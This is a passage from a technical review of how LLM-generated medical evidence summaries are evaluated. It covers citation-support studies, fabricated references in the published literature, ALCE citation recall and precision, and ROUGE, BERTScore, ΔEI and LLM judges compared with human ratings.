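Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ran a larger test in which models wrote prose answers. They had 14 models answer 222 synthetic questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a short verbatim quotation after every claim. A program checked the quotations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether they supported every detail of the claim. The table shows results for six of the models as shares of each model's claims.

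| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Same, after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most shortfalls were details that did not appear in the quoted passage. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the passage it quoted gave only the dose and purpose. A prescriber would need to know when to start the aspirin and could not confirm it from the quotation.

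For the last column, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the guideline sections each model had read. It found the missing support for most of these claims, so Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had mainly quoted too little. The instructions probably contributed by asking for a *short* quotation. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues told the models to cover every point of the claim, support improved for most models, though a gap remained. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but did worse even on sentences of similar length.

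DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also one of the 14 systems tested. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its judgments, and each agreed with it closely (kappa 0.86 and 0.81), so the figures in the middle column are probably reliable. The test was easier than summarising trials because GPT-4o mini wrote each question from one subsection of a guideline.

### Tracing words back to the input

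TrialsSummarizer, described in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad, Marshall and colleagues, 2023), is an early system with tracing built into its model. Given a query such as "statins to reduce the risk of stroke", it finds matching randomised trials in a database, ranks them by the number of patients divided by a risk-of-bias score, and summarises the top five.

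Other programs first extract four kinds of text from the trials: descriptions of the patients, the treatments, the outcomes, and the sentences that state the main findings. The summariser is a version of BART whose last two decoder layers exist in four versions, called heads, one for each kind of text. The heads share the rest of the model, but each proposes the next word using only its own kind of text. The system then mixes the proposals:

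P(word) = *z*₁P₁(word) + *z*₂P₂(word) + *z*₃P₃(word) + *z*₄P₄(word)

The weights *z* add up to 1, and the model recalculates them for every word. Suppose the findings head gives "effective" a probability of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.9, while the patients head gives it 0.01 and has a weight of 0.1. The total probability of "effective" is then 0.451, of which 0.45 comes from the findings, so when the reader clicks on the word, the interface shows the findings of the trials.

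One of the researchers, a doctor, tried the system on the flu drug oseltamivir. An ordinary version without separate heads generated the claim that there was no consensus on the best dose. The doctor had to read all the inputs to check this claim and found no such uncertainty in them. With the multi-headed version, the doctor could find the text behind "effective" and behind the description of the patients in two clicks.

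The trace helps a reader find the source of a word, but the source may not support it. In another query, the multi-headed model wrote that chloroquine was effective against COVID-19, which the supplied trials did not support. The doctor noticed the error using the trace and switched to a template with the opposite verdict, which the model then filled in. This is a sensible division of work, but it requires the person to know the right answer. The trace also leads to one kind of text combined from five trials, so the reader still has to work out which trial a claim is based on.

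Ramprasad and colleagues concluded that unsupported and incorrect statements made the models "not yet ready for use in this domain". They put a warning on the interface, showed only selected examples, and called for a trial with users. The two versions had similar automatic scores, so the heads did not make the text noticeably more accurate. Newer models write far better than BART, but this design requires changing the model itself, which customers of commercial models cannot do.

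### How often cited sources support medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker called SourceCheckup. It breaks each LLM response into single statements and uses a language model to check each statement against the sources the response cites (Stanford HAI, *Generating Medical Errors*). In an early test, that model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

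Wu and colleagues applied it to seven models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained something their sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

The two GPT-4o figures together suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of responses with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in a response therefore has good reason to suspect the others.

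*OpenBioRQ* (2026) is a newer benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost all the citations by Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 pointed to real records, while GLM-5.1 invented many, mostly trial registration numbers. Among 4,649 real citations, the cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4%, partly supported it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%. With a different model as judge, the unsupported share was 10.6%. Finding citations for open research questions is harder than for everyday medical ones, so comparing these figures with those for GPT-4o can't show whether models are improving.

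Some studies test only whether the reference details are correct. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* asked the model about orthopaedic guidelines and found that 49.34% of its citations matched the PubMed record in every detail. A small typing error counted as much as an invented paper, which makes the result look worse than it is. But a correctly cited study could still be irrelevant, so the share of useful citations may be even lower.

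Invented references have also entered the published literature. *Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, reports an audit of PubMed Central's open-access collection. According to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part, the team checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million articles from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 references to papers that do not exist, spread over 2,810 articles. In one article, 18 of 30 references were fake.

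Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had fabricated references in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers thus rose tenfold, while the 12-fold rise in most headlines refers to the references themselves. The sharpest growth began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. The timing suggests that these tools are a cause, but it doesn't show how any particular reference was produced.

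A system that takes its studies from a database can avoid this error, because software can reject any citation that is not on the retrieved list. It can still copy a fabricated reference from a published review, since some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

### Citation recall and precision

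To compare how well systems cite their sources, Gao and colleagues defined two scores for their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). Both use a model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. Let φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if passage *P* implies statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be the set of passages that *s* cites.

- Citation recall of a statement is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
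- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In words, it does not support the statement alone, and the other citations manage without it.
- Citation precision of *c* is 1 if the statement's recall is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

Each response gets two scores: its average recall over statements and its average precision over citations. Recall falls when a statement has too little support, and precision falls when the response cites unnecessary sources. A response can score well on both by copying its first source, so Gao and colleagues also measured fluency and correctness.

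Recall is measured on the cited passages together, so it suits a sentence that combines two facts from two papers. Precision is less suitable for sentences about a whole body of evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision rule misses citations that support only part of a statement, and most citations in an evidence summary are of this kind.

### A sentence that no single trial supports

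Suppose five invented trials test whether a drug prevents relapses, and a summary contains the sentence "Most trials found no significant reduction in relapses." The trials gave these results:

| Trial | Relapses with the drug | Relapses with placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Significant reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.75 (0.49 to 1.15) | No |
| B | 24 of 150 | 30 of 150 | 0.80 (0.49 to 1.30) | No |
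| C | 40 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) | No |
| D | 70 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.70 (0.53 to 0.93) | Yes |
| E | 60 of 400 | 84 of 400 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.97) | Yes |

The sentence is true, since three of the five trials found no significant reduction. But a checker that compares it with one trial at a time will reject it all five times, because a single trial's result can't show what most trials found. Trials D and E even appear to contradict the sentence. A system that deletes unsupported statements would delete it.

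ALCE's recall scores the sentence correctly if it cites all five trials and the inference model can count their results, because the five passages together imply the sentence. Precision is too low, however, because it treats the two citations that show readers the opposing evidence as irrelevant. Without trial A, the remaining trials split two against two, so they no longer support the sentence and A counts as relevant. The same holds for B and C. Without trial D, three of the remaining four trials still found no significant reduction, so D counts as irrelevant, and so does E. Precision is therefore 3 out of 5, or 60%.

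Checking only the *cited* trials together is also too lenient because it misses contrary evidence in uncited trials. Suppose the summary claims that "no trial found a significant reduction" and cites A, B and C, none of which found one. A lenient inference model would accept the sentence, although D and E refute it. ALCE allows at most three citations per statement, so a system could not cite all five trials.

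The check therefore has to cover every trial in the review, whatever the sentence cites. It needs four things:

1. a list of the included trials, fixed before the model writes;
2. the result of each trial for the same outcome and the same length of follow-up, with the passage it came from;
3. a rule for "no significant reduction", here that the 95% interval includes 1;
4. code that applies the rule, counts the trials and compares three out of five with the word "most".

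The check has to stop if results are missing. If the extraction step failed on trial A, the count would be two against two, and the program would reject a true sentence. If extraction failed on D and E, the program would accept the false claim that no trial found a reduction.

Verbatim quotations fit the second requirement well, because a statement such as "30 of 200 patients relapsed" appears in a single paper. The summary sentence links to the table, and each cell links to its passage. A language model that instead judged the sentence against all five abstracts in one step would have to find and count the results correctly, which is the same work that the summariser may have just got wrong.

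The sentence is true and faithful and passes this check, but it repeats the vote-counting mistake and would lead most readers to think that the drug does not work. All five trials favoured the drug, and inverse-variance pooling gives a risk ratio of 0.74 (interval 0.63 to 0.86).

A better sentence would be "The drug probably reduces relapses by about a quarter." None of the five papers contains the figure 0.74, so no quotation can support it. The program has to recalculate it from the 20 event and patient counts in the table and check that "about a quarter" matches the result. The word "probably" needs a separate link to the certainty rating and to the reasons for it, such as the risk of bias in particular trials.

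## Automatic scores for generated summaries

Few researchers who develop summarisers have a table of trial results to check sentences against. They usually compute a score that compares each summary with the reviewers' conclusion, because ratings by people are slow and expensive. Wallace and colleagues spent nearly $2,000 on doctors' ratings of summaries for 100 reviews, which a team could not afford to repeat after every change to its system.

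### Counting shared words

The standard score for summaries is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). Lin (2004) introduced several versions, all of which count what a generated summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between.

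Let *L* be the length of that series, *m* the number of words in the reference and *n* the number in the summary. Recall is *L*/*m*, precision is *L*/*n*, and the F1 score that combines them is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

The invented reference "The drug is not effective in adults with mild asthma" has 10 words. A summary that drops "not" keeps the other 9 words in order, so *L* is 9, recall is 0.9, precision is 1 and F1 is 18/19, or 0.95. A correct 10-word paraphrase that shares only "adults with mild asthma" with the reference has an *L* of 4 and an F1 of 8/20, or 0.40.

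| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is effective in adults with mild asthma" (false) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| "Adults with mild asthma gained no benefit from the drug" (true) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Every word counts the same in this calculation, and "not" is one word in ten.

Automatic scores also miss factual errors in real summaries. Wallace and colleagues tested five versions of their summarizer, and all had ROUGE-L scores between 0.26 and 0.27, although a doctor judged 34 of 100 summaries factual for the worst version and 54 for the best. Across all the rated summaries, those with higher ROUGE-L scores had slightly better factual ratings, but the association was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). The researchers suspect that ROUGE-L mostly reflected fluency, which was good in every version.

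### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore is intended to give credit for paraphrases. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) point out in *BERTScore* that word overlap favours "people like visiting places abroad" over "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars". Their score instead compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each token in its context. Tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

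The software scales each embedding to length 1, so the product of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way. With *x* for the tokens of the reference and *y* for those of the summary:

- recall = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ), the average similarity between each reference token and its closest match in the summary;
- precision = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ), the same average taken over the summary's tokens;
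- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A missing "not" still lowers the score only slightly. If the nine shared words match at 0.97 and the best match for "not" is 0.6, recall is 0.93, precision is 0.97 and F1 is 0.95, the same as the false sentence's ROUGE-L score.

Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling each score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of random sentence pairs. If random pairs averaged 0.80, a raw score of 0.84 would become 0.20. This spreads the scores out but does not change how the summaries rank.

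The score did well on machine translation, the task on which its developers tested it most. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.999 for systems translating German into English, but that figure was calculated from the average scores of whole systems. Summarising also differs from translation because a summariser has to work out the result, while a translator starts from a sentence that already states it. A summary can therefore give the wrong result in words very close to the right ones.

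Ha and colleagues found on their MedMeta benchmark that conclusions written from abstracts with reversed findings had practically the same BERTScore as conclusions written from the true abstracts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scores were 0.845 and 0.855, respectively. For five of the seven models, the conclusions from reversed abstracts scored slightly higher, though by less than the margin of error.

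### Scoring the direction of effect

Wallace and colleagues tried to score the finding itself with a measure they call findings-JSD. One classifier picks out the sentence in a text that states the main finding. Another gives the probabilities that this sentence does and does not report a significant difference. Findings-JSD measures how far apart these probabilities are for the generated summary and the reference.

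The measure of distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* with the average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*),

which is 0 when *P* and *Q* are identical.

Summaries with a larger divergence had lower factual ratings. This link was statistically significant but weak, with findings-JSD accounting for 5% of the variation in the doctor's ratings (R² = 0.05). Findings-JSD also did not differ significantly between the versions with and without tagged input (p = 0.40), whereas the doctor's ratings differed clearly (p ≈ 0.001).

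The score is weak partly because Wallace and colleagues merged two categories that the classifier's training data kept separate, significant increases and significant decreases. A summary saying that a drug significantly raises the death rate therefore gets a perfect score against a reference saying that the drug significantly lowers it.

Such reversals may be too rare to matter much. People who checked a sample of 133 MS² summaries by hand found only one. A more common confusion, found in 11 of the 133, was between "no effect" and "insufficient evidence". The classifier has no category for insufficient evidence. In the review of vitamin B12 tablets, for example, DeYoung and colleagues' version of the classifier labelled the statement that an effect "has not yet been adequately documented" as "no change".

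DeYoung and colleagues distinguished increases from decreases in their own measure, ΔEI (delta evidence inference). For every pairing of a treatment and an outcome in a review, the classifier gives probabilities for "increases", "decreases" and "no change", once from the reference and once from the generated summary. The distance between these two sets of probabilities is the square root of their Jensen-Shannon divergence. ΔEI is the average distance over all pairings, so lower is better.

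The reported score for total disagreement is 0.83, which follows from the formula when, for example, the classifier is certain that the reference reports an increase, *P* = (1, 0, 0), and that the summary reports a decrease, *Q* = (0, 1, 0).

1. The average *M* is (½, ½, 0).
2. The sum for *P* has one term that is not zero, 1 × ln(1/½) = ln 2. The sum for *Q* is also ln 2.
3. The divergence is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = ln 2, or 0.693.
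4. The distance is √(ln 2), or 0.83.

If half the pairings agree perfectly and half disagree totally, the average ΔEI is 0.42, so a score of 0.42 means that 50% of the directions are wrong, not 42%. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum would be 1.

The distance between any two different categories is 0.83, so a summary that reports harm where the reviewers found a benefit scores no worse than one that reports no change. The distance also hides disagreement when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier gives "increases" 60% and "no change" 40% for the reference, and the reverse for the summary, the most likely labels differ but the distance is only 0.14.

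Averaging further reduces the effect of each error on the score. MS² has about 18 pairings per review, many of them combinations that nobody studied, so reversing the one result that matters to a clinician adds less than 0.05 to the average. The paper describes the score as an average but gives a formula for a sum, so other researchers who reimplement it may get different numbers.

### Testing the scores against people

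The most thorough test of these scores on medical evidence came out of the 2022 shared task on Multi-document Summarization for Literature Review (MSLR). Teams generated conclusions for the Cochrane and MS² collections, and a public leaderboard ranked their systems by ROUGE, BERTScore and ΔEI. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) had people rate the output of six systems from the Cochrane part.

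Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine compared 597 generated summaries with the reviewers' conclusions, about 100 per system. For each pair they answered eight questions:

- whether the summary was fluent;
- whether its population, its intervention and its outcome each matched the reference (three questions);
- which direction of effect the reference reported, and which the summary reported;
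- how strong the claim was in the reference, and how strong in the summary.

Wang and colleagues turned the answers into four ratings between 0 and 1: fluency, agreement on population, intervention and outcome (PIO), agreement on direction, and agreement on strength. They calculated how each automatic score correlated with each rating. They also added scores of their own. ClaimVer uses a model trained to verify scientific claims to embed the whole summary and the whole reference, then compares the two embeddings. PIO-Overlap extracts the population, intervention and outcome phrases from both texts and calculates the share of the reference's phrases that also appear in the summary.

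| Score | Fluency | PIO | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| ΔEI (lower is better) | 0.07 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| ClaimVer | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| PIO-Overlap | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

All three leaderboard scores were practically unrelated to every rating. ΔEI is meant to measure direction, but its correlation with the direction rating was −0.06, which has the right sign but is too small to be useful. Only PIO-Overlap clearly correlated with any rating, and only with the one for PIO. It would still give the asthma summary a full score with "not" removed, because the drug and the patients are the same.

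Some of these ratings were noisy, which can lower a correlation. When both annotators rated the same summaries, their kappa was only 0.24 for outcomes and 0.33 for populations, so PIO-Overlap may be somewhat better than its correlation of 0.36 suggests. But they agreed well on direction (0.85 for the references and 0.78 for the summaries), so the lack of correlation with direction is due to the scores rather than noisy ratings.

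The paper's best-known finding is about rankings. The next table ranks the six systems by the automatic scores and by people, with 1 as the best. For the preference column, five raters chose which of two summaries better reflected the reference, in 452 comparisons. The last column shows how often each system repeated its most common eight-word phrase, usually "there is insufficient evidence to support the use".

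| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | ΔEI | PIO-Overlap | People: PIO | People: direction | People: preference | Summaries with favourite phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 18.7% |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 65.1% |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 22.8% |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9.4% |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 55.5% |
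| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 59.1% |

SciSpace ranked first on BERTScore, but people ranked it last for both PIO and preference. The Spearman correlation with the human PIO ranking, on a scale from 1 (identical rankings) to −1 (reversed), is −0.77 for BERTScore and −0.66 for ROUGE.

These negative correlations are weaker evidence than the near-zero correlations across 597 summaries. Two unrelated rankings of only six systems would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.77 about one time in ten. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE and BERTScore don't measure what the annotators measured. Whether they reliably rank worse systems higher is still an open question. The 0.94 correlation between PIO-Overlap and the human PIO ranking is much harder to attribute to chance.

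The automatic rankings also differed between the leaderboard, which used the whole test set and averaged differently, and the reviews that people had rated. The BART baseline ranked first of the six on ΔEI on the leaderboard but last on the rated reviews, while SciSpace went from last to first on BERTScore.

The repeated phrases may explain some of this. The most common eight-word phrase in the reviewers' conclusions appeared in only 1.5% of them. Up to 90% of the long phrases that the systems repeated came from conclusions in the training set, so the systems had learned a few stock conclusions and used them far too often. A stock conclusion overlaps a little with many references, which raises its ROUGE score, but it is often wrong. Ranking the six systems by how seldom they repeated their most common phrase gives almost the same order as the human ranking for direction (Spearman correlation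 0.94). That comparison was not part of the paper and should not become a new score, but it agrees with the human ranking better than any automatic score in the table.

Human preferences were also a poor guide to direction. People were asked which summary was more accurate, but their combined preferences ranked the systems much as fluency did (0.71) and bore almost no relation to the ranking for direction (0.03).

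All six systems were fine-tuned models of the 2022 generation, and none wrote summaries nearly as accurate as the reviewers'. Hsu and colleagues later found that ROUGE and BERTScore correlated fairly well with experts' factuality ratings (0.59 and 0.56) for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-7B. However, they compared summaries with the source studies instead of a reference conclusion, and their ROUGE measured only recall, which favours long text that repeats the studies one by one. The question they asked the experts also favoured such text, which may be why the scores and ratings agree.

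### Checking a summary fact by fact

Another approach scores a summary without comparing it to a reference summary. A model splits the text into short claims, as in SourceCheckup, and a checker decides whether the source supports each one. The score is the share of supported claims.

In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) used this method to check ten models' summaries of abstracts from prostate cancer papers. Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B) extracted claims from the summaries, then voted on whether the title and abstract supported each claim. The researchers counted a claim as a hallucination, meaning that the source did not support it, if at least three models voted no.

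For comparison, the panel also checked plain-language summaries that people had written about other cancer papers. In all, it voted on 19,646 claims from 226 summaries. The average of 87 claims per summary is probably so high because five models extracted many of the same claims.

The panel classed 9.6% of the claims in the models' scientific summaries as hallucinations, against 40.6% in the plain-language summaries written by people. The higher rate does not show that people make more things up. They were writing for the public and added background that was not in the abstract, and the panel classed any such addition as unsupported, even if it was true.

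To test the panel, GPT-4o altered each of 1,076 claims in three ways, ranging from subtle changes to outright contradictions. The panel rejected most of the contradictions but accepted altered claims more often when the changes were subtler. The judges compared the claims with the short summary they came from, which is easier than checking them against the source. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" is a subtle alteration, and this kind of error matters most in an evidence summary.

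Human experts also judged 631 of the claims. The panel's verdicts agreed with the experts' combined verdicts at a kappa of 0.67, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.43. These figures aren't directly comparable, because combining votes cancels out individual errors, so two panels will usually agree better than two individuals even if every member is equally good. Stenzl and colleagues nonetheless present the result as the panel outperforming people.

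The 0.67 is also the best result from several voting rules. It comes from accepting a claim only if four of the five models support it, whereas the 9.6% hallucination rate comes from a rule that requires only three. The stricter rule would give a higher rate.

Like other sentence-by-sentence checks, this one misses omissions, so a summary consisting of one true sentence scores 100%. It also weights all claims equally, so a summary that reverses the main result but gets its other 19 claims right scores 95%.

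Stenzl and colleagues tested summaries of single abstracts. With many studies, a correct claim may have no supporting sentence in the sources because it describes all of them together. Hsu and colleagues applied FIZZ, a strict score based on the worst-supported fact in a summary, to 30 Cochrane topics. The reviewers' own text scored 0.00, below nearly all the models' summaries. In that experiment, scores designed to measure factuality correlated only weakly with the experts' factuality ratings.

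### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. It can recognise a paraphrase and notice a missing "not", which makes it the obvious replacement for ROUGE. Most of the benchmarks from 2026 rely on one, but it is hard to show that its scores mean what a person's would.

Ha and colleagues designed and validated the judges for the MedMeta benchmark in some detail. They filtered 82,233 reviews and meta-analyses published from 2018 onwards down to 81, covering 24 medical specialties. The three judges are Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B, and the benchmark averages their scores, which range from 0 to 5. The judges' instructions cover the main finding, specific numbers and comparisons, caveats, implications and safety. A score of 3 means that the main findings match but details are missing. The judges do not see the abstracts.

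Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 3.17. According to the paper's abstract, it got this score with "oracle retrieval", in which the model receives exactly the right studies, but the results table lists the score under the version with search. In that version, the model breaks the title into sub-questions, and the software retrieves five or ten abstracts for each from a collection of 25,000.

| Model | All the correct abstracts | Search, ten per sub-question | Search, five per sub-question |
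|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.16 | 3.17 | 3.03 |
| o4-mini | 2.79 | 2.94 | 2.90 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 2.46 | 2.68 |
| Gemma 27B | 2.58 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | 2.55 | 2.13 | 2.10 |

Having to search did not lower the scores of the two strongest models, but it lowered those of the smaller models by up to 0.45 points. The search was easier than in a real review, where most of the work is rejecting studies that look relevant. The 22,750 irrelevant abstracts were a random sample of PubMed, so few of them would have been about the same drug.

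To validate the judges, the team had three people score each conclusion for 20 meta-analyses, using the same instructions. The table compares the average human score with the average judge score. The last column gives the limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences (human minus judge).

| Conclusions by | Correlation | Average difference | Limits of agreement |
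|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, without abstracts | 0.81 | +0.27 | −1.08 to 1.62 |
| Gemma, without abstracts | 0.70 | +0.10 | −1.58 to 1.78 |
| MedGemma, with abstracts | 0.74 | +0.14 | −1.18 to 1.46 |
| Gemma, with abstracts | 0.65 | +0.31 | −1.42 to 2.04 |

The paper's headline correlation, 0.81, is the highest of the four, but it comes from conclusions that the model wrote without reading any studies. For the benchmark's intended task, the correlations are 0.74 and 0.65. These estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only twenty items. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.57 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.81 and about 0.29 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.65.

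The limits of agreement are more informative. Even with the narrowest limits in the table, people might give anything from just under 2 to 4.5 to a conclusion that the judges score at 3, so the score is no basis for approving or rejecting a single summary. It is much better for comparing models, because averaging over 81 conclusions shrinks the errors to about a ninth of their size if they are independent. The gap of 0.58 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma is therefore probably real. This assumes that the judges are equally lenient towards every model, which the team could check only for Gemma and MedGemma, and one of the judges, o4-mini, was also one of the models being compared.

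The human raters, whom Ha and colleagues call medical experts, were three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth. Each group averaged two years' experience or less. That may be enough expertise to decide whether two conclusions have the same main finding. It is harder to notice that a conclusion overstates the certainty or omits a side effect that would change a prescription, and agreement with these raters is weak evidence that the automatic judges can do it.

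Hsu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for summaries with those of their own experts, who had more advanced training. Both scored the summaries against the source abstracts. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality. Agreement measured by kappa, which also requires the scores themselves to match, was 0.50 for coverage, 0.35 for factuality and 0.04 for coherence, which is about the level expected by chance.

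Even the 0.55 may be too high. GPT-4's average scores for factuality and coverage are identical in all seven rows of the paper's results, including the margins of error, whereas the experts scored factuality well below coverage every time. Either someone copied the wrong column, or GPT-4 gave the same mark for both questions. If it gave the same mark, it was judging general quality and would have missed the errors in a summary that covered every study but misreported some. In a related task, where GPT-4 picked the better of two summaries, giving it eight examples of the experts' choices lowered its agreement with them on every criterion.

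How well model judges agree with experts depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models voted on whether summaries of patient records contained particular facts. Their votes matched the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Finding a stated fact in a short text is about the easiest task for a judge. When Stenzl and colleagues asked their panel to rank three summaries by relevance, its agreement with the experts was only 0.16. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.11, so there was hardly a human standard to match.

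*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on clinical second opinions, cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. The paper recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, which seems right. For evidence summaries, a team would need separate validation results for direction, certainty and omissions, which neither MedMeta nor Hsu and colleagues reports.

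### The limits of a reference conclusion

ROUGE, BERTScore, ΔEI and MedMeta's judges all treat the reviewers' conclusion as the right answer, but that conclusion can be out of date. The wording of the cystic fibrosis review changed between its 2003, 2011 and 2022 versions as trials accumulated, and a system that found the newest trials would lose marks against an older version. Wang and colleagues also note that different teams' reviews of the same question sometimes contradict each other. The same summary could then be marked right or wrong depending on which review the researchers collected.

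The reference may also rest on data missing from the abstracts, so Ha and colleagues screened MedMeta's conclusions for whether a reader could infer them from the abstracts. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did the screening and then came first on the benchmark, so the screening may have favored questions that suited it. The team argues that consistent results across different model families make a serious bias unlikely, but having people screen even a sample would have been better evidence.

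A model's training data may include the reference summary. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues were able to search BART's training text and confirm that it contained none of the Cochrane conclusions. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models. Ha and colleagues limited the MedMeta benchmark to papers from 2018 to 2025 to reduce the risk, but a model released in 2025 could have trained on most of them. Comparing a model's scores on meta-analyses published before and after its training cutoff would show how much of its result comes from memorization. This would be easy to do because the benchmark's papers are spread across the years.

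Finally, a reference conclusion can contain two messages, for example that the evidence is unreliable but hints at a small benefit. If a summary reports only that the evidence is unreliable, it is unclear whether it has captured the conclusion or missed half of it. When a second doctor rescored some of the summaries for Wallace and colleagues, he and the first doctor disagreed most often about references of this kind. Their agreement on factual accuracy was close to zero (kappa 0.04), and the second doctor gave 1.62 points more on average. The annotators in the MSLR study also had trouble grading how strong the reviewers' claims were (kappa 0.30), although they agreed well on the generated summaries (0.77), perhaps because stock phrases are easier to grade. Ambiguous references therefore limit the precision of any score that depends on them.

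None of these scores can be used on a new question, because there is no reference summary yet. Good scores on old reviews are some reason to trust a system, but the only way to test the summary a clinician is about to read is to check it against the sources.

### Closed questions

Benchmarks such as MedEvidence have the model choose from fixed answers instead of writing prose. Scoring is then exact and easy, and fluent writing does not raise the score. Readers can calculate what guessing would score and see which kinds of answer a model gets wrong, for instance that it seldom picks "uncertain effect". ROUGE has no such baseline, and readers cannot tell from a score of 0.27 whether a summary got the direction of the effect right.

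A closed question names the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, so it does not test whether a model can choose which of ten outcomes matters to a patient or mention a harm that nobody asked about. Fixed answer options also usually leave out how certain a finding is, as MedEvidence's do. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* accordingly treats closed benchmarks as incomplete without expert evaluation.

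Researchers could use closed questions to score a generated summary. A model writes the summary without seeing the questions. A reader who has only the summary then answers whether the drug raised, lowered or did not change each outcome, or chooses "not stated". A wrong answer indicates a misstatement, and "not stated" indicates an omission. Scores based on question answering already exist for news summaries, and MedEvidence already has 284 questions that could be used for medical evidence. The reader could be a language model, since LLM judges have agreed best with physicians on finding a stated fact in a short text.

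## Expert judgement of generated summaries

Researchers test automatic scores against ratings by people, so these tests are only as reliable as the ratings. Raters often disagree, some rate every summary generously, and few studies include enough summaries to distinguish between systems of similar quality.

### How a rating study works

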